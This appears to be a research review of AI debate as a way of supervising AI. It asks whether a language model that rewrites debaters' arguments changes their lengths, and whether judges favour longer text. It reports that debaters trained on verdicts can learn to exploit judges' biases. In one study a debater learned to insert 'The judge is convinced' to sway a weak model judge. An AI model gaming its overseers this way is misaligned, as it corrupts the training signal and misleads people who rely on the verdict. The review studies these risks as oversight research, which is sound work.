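# Length differences created when an AI rewrites arguments, and judges' preference for the longer one

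## AI debate, and why arguments might be rewritten before a judge reads them

AI debate is a procedure in which AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge is usually a person who knows less about the question than the systems do. Researchers study the procedure as a way of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check, such as a proof thousands of pages long. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) start from the worry that people will struggle to judge AI systems that match or exceed them at a task. A second system of similar ability could help by pointing out flaws in the first one's output.

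A language model can also rewrite both arguments into a common form before the judge reads them. This is meant to help the judge compare what the arguments claim and pay less attention to how well each one reads. But rewriting may change how long the arguments are, and there is evidence that judges favour longer ones.

### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set the procedure out as a game:

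1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system wins and the other loses, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge knew neither fact at the start and did not have to consider everything that could affect the choice. One line of objections and replies is enough if each debater is good at finding the most damaging objection.

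The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that holds, lying is a losing strategy, and a system trained to win learns to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter, but they support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Let H be the judge's check, which returns yes or no. In a two-step debate on a question q, Alice makes a statement x and Bob replies with y. Alice wins if she can find an x for which H(q, x, y) is yes whatever y Bob chooses. More exchanges let H settle a wider range of questions. With enough of them, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle problems as hard as perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. However, the theorem lets the mathematician choose a suitable H, while a real debate has to rely on human judges as they are.

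The judge's choice between the two answers, called the verdict, can settle a question immediately. It can also serve as a training signal if developers hold many debates and reward whatever the winning system did in each. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict verdicts and letting it decide most debates. That model would presumably learn to reproduce the judges' mistakes as well as their sound decisions.

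Recent evidence that people can judge AI debates is moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of the same model. The study was designed so that about half of the judges would start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, so judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy did not rise when a single system argued for one answer unopposed.

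### Errors that judges share

Judges' mistakes do more harm when the judges tend to make the same ones. Suppose each judge picks the right answer 60% of the time and the judges err independently. A majority vote of three is then right about 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 75%. But if something in the arguments misleads all of them a little, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the same majorities are right about 35% and 25% of the time, and adding judges makes the result worse. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, draw this warning from Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result behind the arithmetic.

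The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has made the problem a research priority under the name "systematic human error". In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, UK AISI attributes such error to limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, among other causes, and asks how to keep it out of the judgements that train AI models. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an institute post, distinguishes it from random error by modelling the human judge as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers. Asking a question often enough recovers the right answer if the function is only noisy, but if it is consistently wrong about that question, repetition confirms the error and the oversight procedure has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

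Language models on the same panel can make many of the same errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels made up of copies of one Qwen3 model had errors that correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 on one benchmark, so the extra members added almost nothing. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Carro and colleagues likewise found that majority voting preserved the error when the judges were copies of one model and most of them held the same false belief. In the same experiments, voting raised the accuracy of human groups, whose members differ from one another more than copies of a model do. Voting can therefore help human panels when people's errors differ, but it can't remove a preference that most readers share.

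A judge's biases matter more when debaters are trained on the verdicts, because the debaters will learn to use whatever persuades the judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A strong enough judge ends up less biased than before because each debater exposes the other's tricks, while a weak judge becomes more biased as the debaters learn to exploit those biases. They suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, but they say this is only intuition and they do not know which side of it people are on.

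Human debaters have faced the same pressure for decades. David Africa, a former champion debater who has also run experiments on AI debate, writes in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* that competitors misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" and talk very fast because judges reward both. This is one person's impression, but AI debaters have shown similar behavior in an experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a deliberately weakened language model as the judge. A debater with no opponent learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced", and the judge's assessments began to repeat that debater's reasoning. The judge's decisions were more reliable when the debater had an opponent, and more reliable still when the debater could answer that opponent.

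Judges may be right about most ordinary questions and still be unreliable in debates. The institute's post points out that trained debaters might steer towards unusual questions, mostly ones from the small fraction that people get wrong.

### Putting both arguments into one style

If judges respond to presentation, one remedy is argument standardisation, which means rewriting opposing arguments into a common style and structure so that judges compare their content. The language model that does this is called the rewriter. An early form of the idea appears in Irving and Askell, who ask whether people judge some styles of debate, such as calm factual statements, better than others, and whether developers could restrict AI debaters to those styles. They allow that emotional debates might be easier to judge. A rewriter would instead impose the chosen style after the debaters had written their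 arguments, whatever style they had used.

One reason to rewrite arguments before a judge reads them is that style affects verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical manipulation of one side of a debate shifted people's verdicts towards that side. UK AISI also notes that methods like debate depend on small changes in the input not producing drastically different outputs, and asks for experiments with people to test whether that holds. If two phrasings of the same argument lead to different verdicts, the training signal partly reflects phrasing. Rewriting arguments in a common style should remove some of that variation.

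A simpler alternative to rewriting is to tell the judge to ignore style. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructs its model judges to disregard presentation and attend only to substance. This has the advantage of leaving the original arguments intact, but it relies on the judge being able to comply, and people are often unaware of what has swayed them.

The closest test of standardisation comes from outside debate. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took US consumers' complaints about financial firms and had language models rewrite each one in 36 versions, with instructions to keep every fact but vary the writer's apparent age, education, social standing and location. AI systems then chose a remedy for each version. Priest then had 18,000 of these versions rewritten in one plain, neutral, polite and chronological style and ran the decisions again. When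 OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made the decisions, the gap in remedies between more and less educated styles shrank by 94% and the gap between social classes by 87%, while the model stayed about as responsive as before to real changes in the facts. In a second system, two of the gaps reversed direction.

Decisions on individual complaints did not become more stable in either system. This is the more worrying result for debate, because a judge gives one verdict on one pair of arguments, and fairness on average does not help a side that loses because of wording. However, the evidence is limited as a guide to debate because the deciders were models, a complaint has no opponent, and the gaps were small to begin with, at most half a percentage point in how often a complainant received money.

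Even if standardisation works as intended, it could remove a clue that helps judges. UK AISI observes that non-experts can judge how far to trust an expert from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. If honest AI debaters write differently from dishonest ones, putting every argument in a common style hides that difference. The strength of this objection depends on whether the difference would survive training. A debater that learns from verdicts has an incentive to sound confident and crisp even when it is wrong, so a clue that works on today's systems could later mislead judges.

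Standardisation also makes the verdict depend on the rewriter. The judge no longer sees what the debaters wrote, so if the rewriter drops a good objection, the judge will miss it unless somebody compares the two texts. Such losses can be hard to spot. When Priest had two outside models check a sample of the study's rewrites for changes of fact that could affect the remedy, one flagged 3.3% of them and the other 11.7%. Because the same rewriter would handle every debate, its biases would also recur. A rewriter that tends to expand technical arguments and compress plain ones, for example, would add a systematic error to a procedure meant to reduce such errors.

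### Padding, elaboration and the length ratio

Length is one of the things a rewriter can change without anyone asking it to. An invented example helps to fix the terms. Two systems debate what killed a gardener's tomato plants. One argues for frost:

> Frost killed the plants. The temperature fell below zero on Tuesday night, and the leaves were black by Wednesday morning.

The other argues for overwatering:

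> Overwatering killed the plants. The pots had no drainage holes, and the gardener later found the roots brown and soft.

Each argument has 20 words. The length ratio, the word count of one argument divided by that of its opponent, is 20/20, or 1. Now a rewriter restates the frost argument:

> There is good reason to conclude that it was frost that killed the plants. It is worth noting that the temperature fell below zero on Tuesday night, and, significantly, the leaves were black by the time Wednesday morning came around.

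This version has 40 words, and the length ratio is 2. Everything the rewriter added is padding: extra words that add no fact, reason or inference. A judge who had the original knew just as much about the plants. Compare a different rewrite, also 40 words long:

> Frost killed the plants. The temperature fell below zero on Tuesday night, and the leaves were black by Wednesday morning. Ice crystals burst leaf cells within hours, whereas root rot takes days to kill a plant. The plants under glass survived.

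Here the extra words are elaboration, because they add facts, reasons or explanation. The judge learns why the timing favours frost over root rot, and that some sheltered plants lived. A judge who switches from overwatering to frost after reading this version may be reasoning well, but one who switches after reading the padded version shows verbosity bias, a preference for longer text beyond what its added content justifies. Liu and colleagues define the bias similarly, as a tendency to favour longer responses whether or not the added content improves them.

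The rewriter could also reach a ratio of 2 by leaving the frost argument alone and cutting the other side to ten words: "Overwatering killed the plants. The pots had no drainage holes." A word count doesn't distinguish this rewrite from the other, but this one removes the evidence of the roots. A judge who then favours frost might be responding to length or to the missing evidence, and we couldn't tell which from the verdict alone.

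Padding can also add more than length. "Good reason to conclude" and "significantly" add no information about tomatoes, but they sound confident, and a reader might respond to the confidence rather than to the number of words. Elaboration raises another problem because it adds new facts, and someone has to decide how much those facts should count before anyone can say that a judge gave them too much credit.

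### From rewriting to a changed verdict

Rewriting may unfairly change a debate's verdict in three steps. First, a rewriter restates two opposing arguments and creates a length asymmetry, moving the ratio of their lengths away from 1 or from the ratio in the originals. Second, the judge prefers longer text and gives the longer argument more credit than its content deserves. Third, the debate is close enough for that extra credit to change the verdict. If the harm happens this way, length matching, which requires the two rewritten arguments to have equal or nearly equal word counts, should prevent it. Any of these steps might not occur. The rewriter might change both lengths in proportion, the judge might be indifferent to a gap of the size that rewriting creates, or the debate might be too one-sided for a small preference to matter. Length matching could also fail if the rewriter meets its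 target by padding one argument and cutting reasons from the other. No published experiment appears to follow the whole sequence from rewriting to verdict. Researchers have measured the steps separately, with different texts and different judges, so we can only infer that they connect.

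## How rewriting by a language model changes the length of an argument

Language models that rewrite arguments usually shorten the long ones and lengthen the very short ones. The most detailed measurements come from *CLEAR* (2025), in which Huber and Niklaus told models to improve more than 700 argumentative texts and compared the results with the originals on 57 measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and persuasiveness.

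### Asking a model to improve an argument

The texts came from three collections. The Microtexts are arguments of about four sentences each, in English and German. The Argument Annotated Essays are student essays of about 320 words each. ArgRewrite V.2 contains 86 student essays about self-driving cars, each in three drafts. Their average length grows from about 520 words in the first draft to 670 in the third.

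Huber and Niklaus tried six models and five ways of prompting them. They excluded two of the models from the analysis because their text was short and barely legible. They report the fullest results for the strongest model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), given examples of human revisions with each request.

| Texts | Average words before (approx.) | Characters before | Characters after | Change |
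|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microtexts | 75 | 472 | 662 | +40% |
| Argument Annotated Essays | 320 | 1,920 | 1,830 | −5% |
| ArgRewrite, first draft | 520 | 3,128 | 2,348 | −25% |
| ArgRewrite, second draft | 570 | 3,464 | 2,512 | −27% |
| ArgRewrite, third draft | 670 | 4,075 | 2,551 | −37% |

*CLEAR* presents the 5% to 37% decreases in length as averages across models, but they match the results for Llama 3.1 alone. The percentages also measure length in characters rather than words. Llama 3.1 replaced short words with longer ones, raising the average word length by 18% to 26%, so the number of words rose by less than 40% on the Microtexts and fell by more than the table shows on the other texts.

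The students' own revisions, by contrast, lengthened the average ArgRewrite essay by 30% between the first draft and the third, starting with changes made after feedback from an expert. This suggests that the models tend to shorten arguments, and that trying to improve an argument doesn't automatically make it shorter.

To see how the texts shrank, Huber and Niklaus matched each rewrite's sentences with those of its original. In the third drafts, Llama 3.1 merged sentences about eight times per essay and deleted or added a whole sentence less than once. All the models in the analysis merged more sentences when the originals were longer. The Microtexts grew mainly because Llama 3.1 made their sentences about 30% longer in words. It mostly kept or rephrased those sentences one for one, and it added a new sentence in only about one text in twenty.

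Merging two sentences can harm an argument if one of them carries a separate reason, but not if they repeat each other. It is hard to tell from *CLEAR* how often each happened. A classifier that labels the role of each sentence found about nine fewer premises per essay in the rewritten third drafts. But it gives each sentence only one label, so two premises combined in one sentence count as one, and its accuracy is only 77%. In a blind comparison, two of the study's authors preferred the rewrite to the original 79% of the time. The cuts can't have done much obvious damage, but a reviewer choosing the better-written text may not notice a missing reason that would matter against an opponent's argument.

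### Asking a model only to rephrase

An instruction to improve an argument lets the model choose what to keep. A rewriter in a debate would have a narrower task, because it should not strengthen either side. Studies of plain rephrasing are closer to that task, although most of the texts they used were not arguments.

An early study, *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (Wang and Spitz, 2024), put 819 paragraphs through four language models and four dedicated writing tools that people already used. The paragraphs came from eight kinds of writing, including novels, instruction manuals and speeches. Among the tools, Wordtune shortened the paragraphs by 9% on average, Rephrase lengthened them by 9%, and Grammarly and Quillbot barely changed their length. All four language models shortened them, Google's Flan-T5 by as much as 25% and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and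 GPT-4 by less. The length changes also varied much more around the average for the models than for the tools, so a moderate average can hide large changes to individual texts. These models are now several generations old, and their exact percentages matter less than this variation.

A recent model with a strict prompt changed length much more consistently. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles in its own words. The prompt told the model to keep everything of substance, including attributed statements, and add no outside information. The average length fell 2.7%, from 511 words to 496. The standard deviation of the change was 4.5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the rewrites should have been between 7% shorter and 2% longer than their originals. The rewrites also used longer and rarer words,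 which probably take slightly more effort to read.

This steadiness can't all be credited to the newer model, because the instructions also differed. Cekini and colleagues explicitly forbade additions and omissions, while Wang and Spitz simply asked for the text to be rephrased. Nobody seems to have given old and new models the same texts and the same instructions. Newer models may even expand more when the prompt allows it. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), which compares how models write, found that 2026 models produced much longer texts than earlier ones, and that average length differed visibly between models. Using different models to rewrite the two arguments in a debate could therefore create a length gap by itself.

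### Why the length changes

One cause seems to be that models tend to produce texts of a typical length. The third drafts in ArgRewrite were originally 30% longer than the first drafts. After rewriting, they were only 9% longer, because Llama 3.1 turned all three sets of drafts into essays of around 2,500 characters. In *Domain Regeneration* (2025), model-regenerated text also varied less in sentence length than the human originals and contained fewer very long sentences.

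Repeated rewriting shows the same tendency. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of models, each rewriting the previous one's output, and found that length drifted towards stable values, though less strongly than some other properties, such as toxicity. A single rewrite would presumably move the length only partway towards those values. This fits *CLEAR*, where long originals still tended to produce long rewrites (with a correlation of about 0.84 between the two lengths).

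Short arguments also get longer because models write out what the author only implied. El Baff, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models*, rewrote arguments from an online debating site to make them more persuasive to liberal or conservative readers. In one example, an opponent of abortion had written that anyone who gets pregnant should "have it and give it up". The rewrite changes this to "carry the pregnancy to term and consider adoption", and the whole argument grows from 48 words to 61. Naming adoption is mild elaboration because it makes the author's reasoning clearer. Other changes, such as replacing "to me" with "in my perspective", are closer to padding.

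Spelling out the reasoning probably accounts for only part of the added length. Huber and Niklaus ran a program that labels how the parts of a text relate to one another. In the rewritten Microtexts, it found 55% more places where one part elaborates on another, but over 80% fewer where one part explains or gives the cause of another. These numbers are rough, because the program picks the right relation only about 58% of the time and the texts are tiny. Still, most of the extra words seem to have added detail, and few seem to have supplied a missing premise. Some of the detail may also be false. Huber and Niklaus read a sample of the rewrites and noticed that Llama 3.1 sometimes invented additional references when the original author had cited some.

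Training may encourage expansion too. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 requests that need only a very short answer, such as the capital of a country. The typical amount of unnecessary text differed about tenfold between models. The paper connects this to earlier evidence that training on preferences rewards longer answers even when they are no better. It also cites evidence that models write more when they are uncertain. If that carries over to rewriting, a model might lengthen whichever argument it understood less well, but nobody appears to have tested this.

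Long texts, by contrast, often contain repetition that can be removed. Huber and Niklaus conclude that the models mostly cut fluff and made the essays more efficient. Wang and Spitz suggest, more worryingly, that models summarise when asked to rephrase because they were trained on summarising. The models were allowed to write far more than the length of the original, so a length limit does not explain the shortening. The difference between the two explanations matters because a summary leaves out points that the author made only once.

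Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, give an example of an argument losing content when a model rewrites it. A student's 140-word paragraph supports self-driving cars but lists four objections: the cars would still have accidents, the technology has a learning curve, other industries would lose profits, and the system couldn't handle some situations. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, cut the paragraph to 90 words and replaced the objections with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. Abdulhai and colleagues chose the example to show distortion, so it may be more distorted than a typical rewrite.

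The wording of the prompt can outweigh all of these tendencies. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used model-rewritten passages, most of them shorter than the human originals. To get longer versions for an experiment, the paper prompted a model to write a slightly longer paraphrase with the same meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues used five prompts on the same essays, ranging from a request to keep to a similar word count to a request for more detail and depth. Some of El Baff and colleagues' prompts asked for the original length "as much as possible", though models may not follow such requests.

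A prompt can also affect length without mentioning it. Priest's standard style for complaints, for example, was plain and polite. A model might cut words to be plain and add phrases to be polite. A debate organiser could easily choose words like these for other reasons and not notice their effect on length.

### What happens to the gap between two arguments

None of these studies rewrote two opposing arguments and compared their lengths, so the effect on a debate has to be worked out from averages. Suppose the arguments have lengths A and B, and rewriting changes them by fractions a and b. The new length ratio is

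(A / B) × (1 + a) / (1 + b).

Rewriting two arguments changes the ratio of their lengths only if their lengths change by different percentages. If both shrink by 20%, the ratio stays the same.

Rewriting can narrow the length gap between a long argument and a short one. If the largest changes in *CLEAR* applied to a 400-word argument and a 100-word one, the long argument would shrink by 37% to 252 words and the short one would grow by 40% to 140, reducing the ratio from 4 to 1.8. This exaggerates the effect, because the 37% cut came from essays averaging about 670 words, and texts nearer to 400 words shrank less. A more realistic comparison is between the average Annotated Essay and the average Microtext, where the ratio of character counts falls from 4.1 to 2.8. The same ratio between the longest ArgRewrite drafts and the Microtexts falls from 8.6 to 3.9.

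On average, then, a rewriter narrows large gaps in length. If judges favour longer text, whether this helps depends on why one argument was longer. Rewriting removes an unearned advantage if the longer argument repeated itself, but if it gave more reasons, the rewriter may drop some of them while adding detail to the weaker side. The short and long texts in *CLEAR* also came from different collections, so some of the contrast may reflect the kind of writing rather than its length.

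Debaters usually write under the same limit, so many debates won't start with a large gap in length. In those debates, the variation in how rewrites change length matters more than the average change. For example, two arguments might each be 200 words long. One is terse, and the rewriter spells out its steps in 230 words. The other makes its main point three times, and the rewriter reduces it to 150. The first is now about 1.5 times as long as the second, even though the average length fell by only 5%.

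These numbers are invented, and the results for GPT-5.6 Terra suggest that a gap this large would be rare with a good model and a strict prompt. If the texts change length independently, and the changes roughly follow a bell curve with the spread that Cekini and colleagues found, two 200-word arguments would typically end up about 10 words apart, and only about one pair in twenty would differ by more than 25. However, news reports are fairly uniform in style, and arguments may differ more in how much they repeat or leave unsaid. A looser prompt would probably also widen the spread, because it doesn't specify how much to cut or explain.

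Part of this variation is random, because a model usually produces a different text each time it runs. No published study seems to have measured how much the length varies when one model rewrites the same argument many times. The nearest evidence is *Robust Length Prediction* (2026), which ran 500 ordinary prompts 16 times each, half of the time with a fixed system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request). The system prompt usually shortened the outputs and often made their length less variable, so fixed instructions should make a rewriter's output length somewhat more consistent. Priest reduced the variation further by running the rewriter at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, so repeated runs on the same text give nearly the same result.

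Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness, but the rewriter will still lengthen a terse argument and shorten a repetitive one every time. If debaters arguing for wrong answers tend to repeat a simple claim while their opponents give compressed technical reasons, the rewriter would consistently lengthen the arguments for the right answers.

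## How people rate a single text when it is made longer

A difference in length between two rewritten arguments can change a verdict only if judges respond to it. The simplest evidence of whether they do comes from studies in which people read a shorter or longer version of one text and rate how good or convincing it is.

People often rate longer texts higher, and this may be reasonable, because someone who has thought hard about a question usually has more to say. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) describes two examples from scientific peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. At a computer vision conference in 2012, authors tended to find longer reviews of their papers slightly more helpful. Another study found that journal articles with longer reviews later received more citations. The longer reviews may have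 contained more useful comments, so neither result shows a bias.

Researchers can separate length from quality by adding words but no new content to a text and seeing whether its ratings rise. They can also use questions with known answers and check whether longer texts make people more accurate or only more confident.

### Padded peer reviews

Goldberg and colleagues padded real reviews in a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version by hand, taking care not to improve it. They opened sections with a sentence restating the heading, repeated the summary elsewhere, wrote out ratings that the reviewer had already given on a multiple-choice form, and copied in the paper's abstract. In one example, they added "The first weakness of the paper concerns the fact that" before an objection.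 The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

The evaluators were 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference or overseen their review. Each received one of the ten papers and one version of its review, without knowing the experiment was about length. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 3 means fair, 4 good and 5 very good, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29.

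Goldberg and colleagues also paired every evaluator who had read the padded version of a review with every evaluator who had read the original. The padded version scored higher in 64% of these pairs, counting each tie as half. If padding had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. Padding also raised evaluators' agreement with each of four statements about the review.

| What evaluators rated | Scale | Gain from padding | Chance that the padded version scored higher |
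|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1 to 7 | 0.56 | 64% |
| Covers all the required aspects | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 71% |
| Gives constructive feedback | −2 to 2 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Supports its evaluations well | −2 to 2 | 0.31 | 59% |
| Shows understanding of the paper | −2 to 2 | 0.25 | 57% |

Coverage scores rose most, and part of that gain may come from how the evaluators read the question. The form described a review with good coverage as one that comments on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. Some of the padding restated the reviewer's soundness and presentation ratings as sentences, so an evaluator looking for such comments would have found more of them. The gain in constructiveness is harder to justify, because the padding gave authors no new advice.

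A gain of 0.56 points is large compared with the differences in quality between reviews. Goldberg and colleagues used the study's other data to estimate how much reviews vary in underlying quality, after allowing for lenient evaluators and random noise. Their estimate implies a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so padding raised ratings by roughly three-quarters of that amount. This comparison depends on a simple statistical model and is only a rough guide. Self-interest had a stronger effect than padding. Authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their own paper 1.4 points above similar reviews that recommended rejecting it.

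Padding raised scores by 0.58 points among ordinary reviewers and by 0.39 among meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. There were only 124 meta-reviewers, so the difference could be chance, and it is unclear whether experience in overseeing reviewers reduces the effect of padding.

This trial is the best evidence that people overrate longer text, because the added words contained nothing that should have raised the scores. It is less clear that the word count itself raised them. Phrases such as "the first weakness" make a review look organised, and a detailed summary copied from the abstract makes the reviewer look well informed. Evaluators may have responded to these signs of care. A rewriter could add the same signs to one side of a debate, which would give that side an unfair advantage even if length was not the cause, and cutting the word count might not remove it.

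The evaluators were also volunteers whose scores had no consequences, so people making real decisions might read more carefully. Each evaluator saw only one version of one review, whereas a judge in a debate can compare two texts.

### Longer explanations of an AI's answer

A peer review has no correct score, so the NeurIPS trial can't show whether length makes people worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) used questions with known answers. The researchers showed 179 US adults answers from three language models to exam or trivia questions, 40 per person. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, using only the model's explanation.

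The explanations came in three lengths. The long ones, written with no instruction about length, had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short ones, the researchers asked for as few words as possible and got medians of 24 to 34. The shortest had a median of nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was, without reasons. Different people saw explanations of different lengths for the same question, so length did not indicate whether the answer was right.

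Longer explanations made people more confident. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for long explanations compared with short ones, which means the data were 25 times as likely if there was a real difference in confidence as if there was none. The Bayes factor was over 100 for short explanations compared with bare nine-word statements. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence of a difference, but it doesn't mean the difference is large.

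The longer explanations made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants had more confidence in the right one 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word statements. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect judgement 100%. In the analysis, this difference between the long and short versions counted as moderate evidence of no effect. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time, but the explanations did not convey this information to participants.

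Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. That is plausible, but the long explanations also contained more reasoning, so the experiment tests the effect of elaboration as much as padding. People may have become more confident because they read the reasons and found them convincing, regardless of length. Some of the short explanations were also defective. One expresses uncertainty about answer A but ends by giving D as the correct answer, which is a good reason to trust it less. The experiment shows that more explanation can raise confidence without helping people spot errors, but it can't show how much of the rise came from length alone.

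Like debate judges, the participants knew less than the system they were judging. In the exam experiments, they also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those cases.

Explanations sometimes change people's accuracy. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether AI answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: an argument for the answer, the model's full reasoning (the text it generates before answering), a summary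 of that reasoning, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept AI answers whether or not they are correct, but their data support this only weakly. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, which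 suggests that it helped people a little. People still accepted about half of the wrong answers in every group, which is worrying.

Palod and colleagues' comparison of the full reasoning with its summary gives a rough idea of the effect of length, although they did not set out to vary it. People accepted 64.5% of answers with the full reasoning and 58.5% with the summary. This fits a preference for longer text, but the summary also left things out and a different model wrote it. People also called the full reasoning helpful only 56.5% of the time, compared with 64% for the summaries and 83% for the arguments in favour of the answer, which were presumably much shorter than the full reasoning.

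People may also catch mistakes best in explanations of medium length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged explanations that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote for 15 critical-thinking questions. The explanations ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers planted an error in the conclusion of seven of them. People had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting a wrong explanation of medium length, compared with 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. They accepted correct explanations 72% to 81% of the time, whatever the length. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a medium-length explanation gives readers enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them.

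The evidence for this is thin. Friedman and colleagues sorted existing explanations into thirds by word count instead of writing each one at three lengths, so each length came with different questions. There were only seven wrong explanations, just over two per group on average, and the medium ones may have contained more obvious errors. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 36% to 71% for medium explanations and 17% to 49% for long ones. Because the planted errors were all in the conclusions, a reader could catch them by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning. A debater defending a wrong answer would probably make the reasoning fit the conclusion.

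### Why readers use length as a cue

The psychology paper *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) proposes that people learn from experience that strong arguments tend to be longer and more detailed, and then apply the rule of thumb "length implies strength" when they can't judge the content.

To test this, Wood and colleagues first asked 120 psychology students to list what they knew about environmental preservation and what they had done about it. A week or two later, each student read an interview with a graduate student who argued against preservation. The interview gave three arguments, either strong or weak, in long versions averaging about 160 words or short versions averaging 71 to 83. The long versions were wordier and had a little more detail, but test readers had rated them about as strong as the short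 ones.

The third of the students who had listed the least moved about 1.5 points further towards the interviewee's view on a 15-point scale when they read a long version. This is substantial, since the average shift across all the students was about two points. Length made no significant difference to the others. The students who had listed the most were persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones, as careful readers should be. Those who had listed the least rated the strong arguments as better, but the strength of the arguments didn't affect how far they changed their minds.

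This fits the theory well, but only about ten of the least informed students read each version. When Wood and colleagues tested directly whether length mattered more to these students than to the others, the result did not reach statistical significance.

The better-informed students still rated the interviewee as more expert when the interview was long, although length had no significant effect on how valid readers found the arguments. The least informed students rated the interviewee's expertise about the same either way, so a higher opinion of the author doesn't seem to explain why the long versions persuaded them. Length can thus change some readers' opinion of an author without changing their minds. When an AI rewrites the arguments in a debate, judging a debater's expertise by length would be a mistake, because the length would partly reflect the rewriter's habits.

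Whether people weigh arguments or fall back on cues depends partly on their knowledge and partly on whether they care about the outcome. Petty and Cacioppo tested the effect of caring in 1984. They asked students to read a case for a new graduation exam, with either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Some students learned that the exam would start the next year and others that it would start in ten years. According to the Japanese summary *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), students whom the exam would not affect responded to the number of arguments and not to their quality. Students who might have to sit the exam responded to quality, and number had no effect on its own. Extra strong arguments made the case more persuasive to them, and extra weak ones made it less persuasive.

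Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, built such findings into a general theory with two routes to persuasion. People either think carefully about the merits of what they read (the central route) or rely on simple cues, such as an attractive speaker or the number of arguments (the peripheral route). "Elaboration" here means the reader's own thinking, not added words. People need both motivation and ability to take the central route, and cues matter more as either declines.

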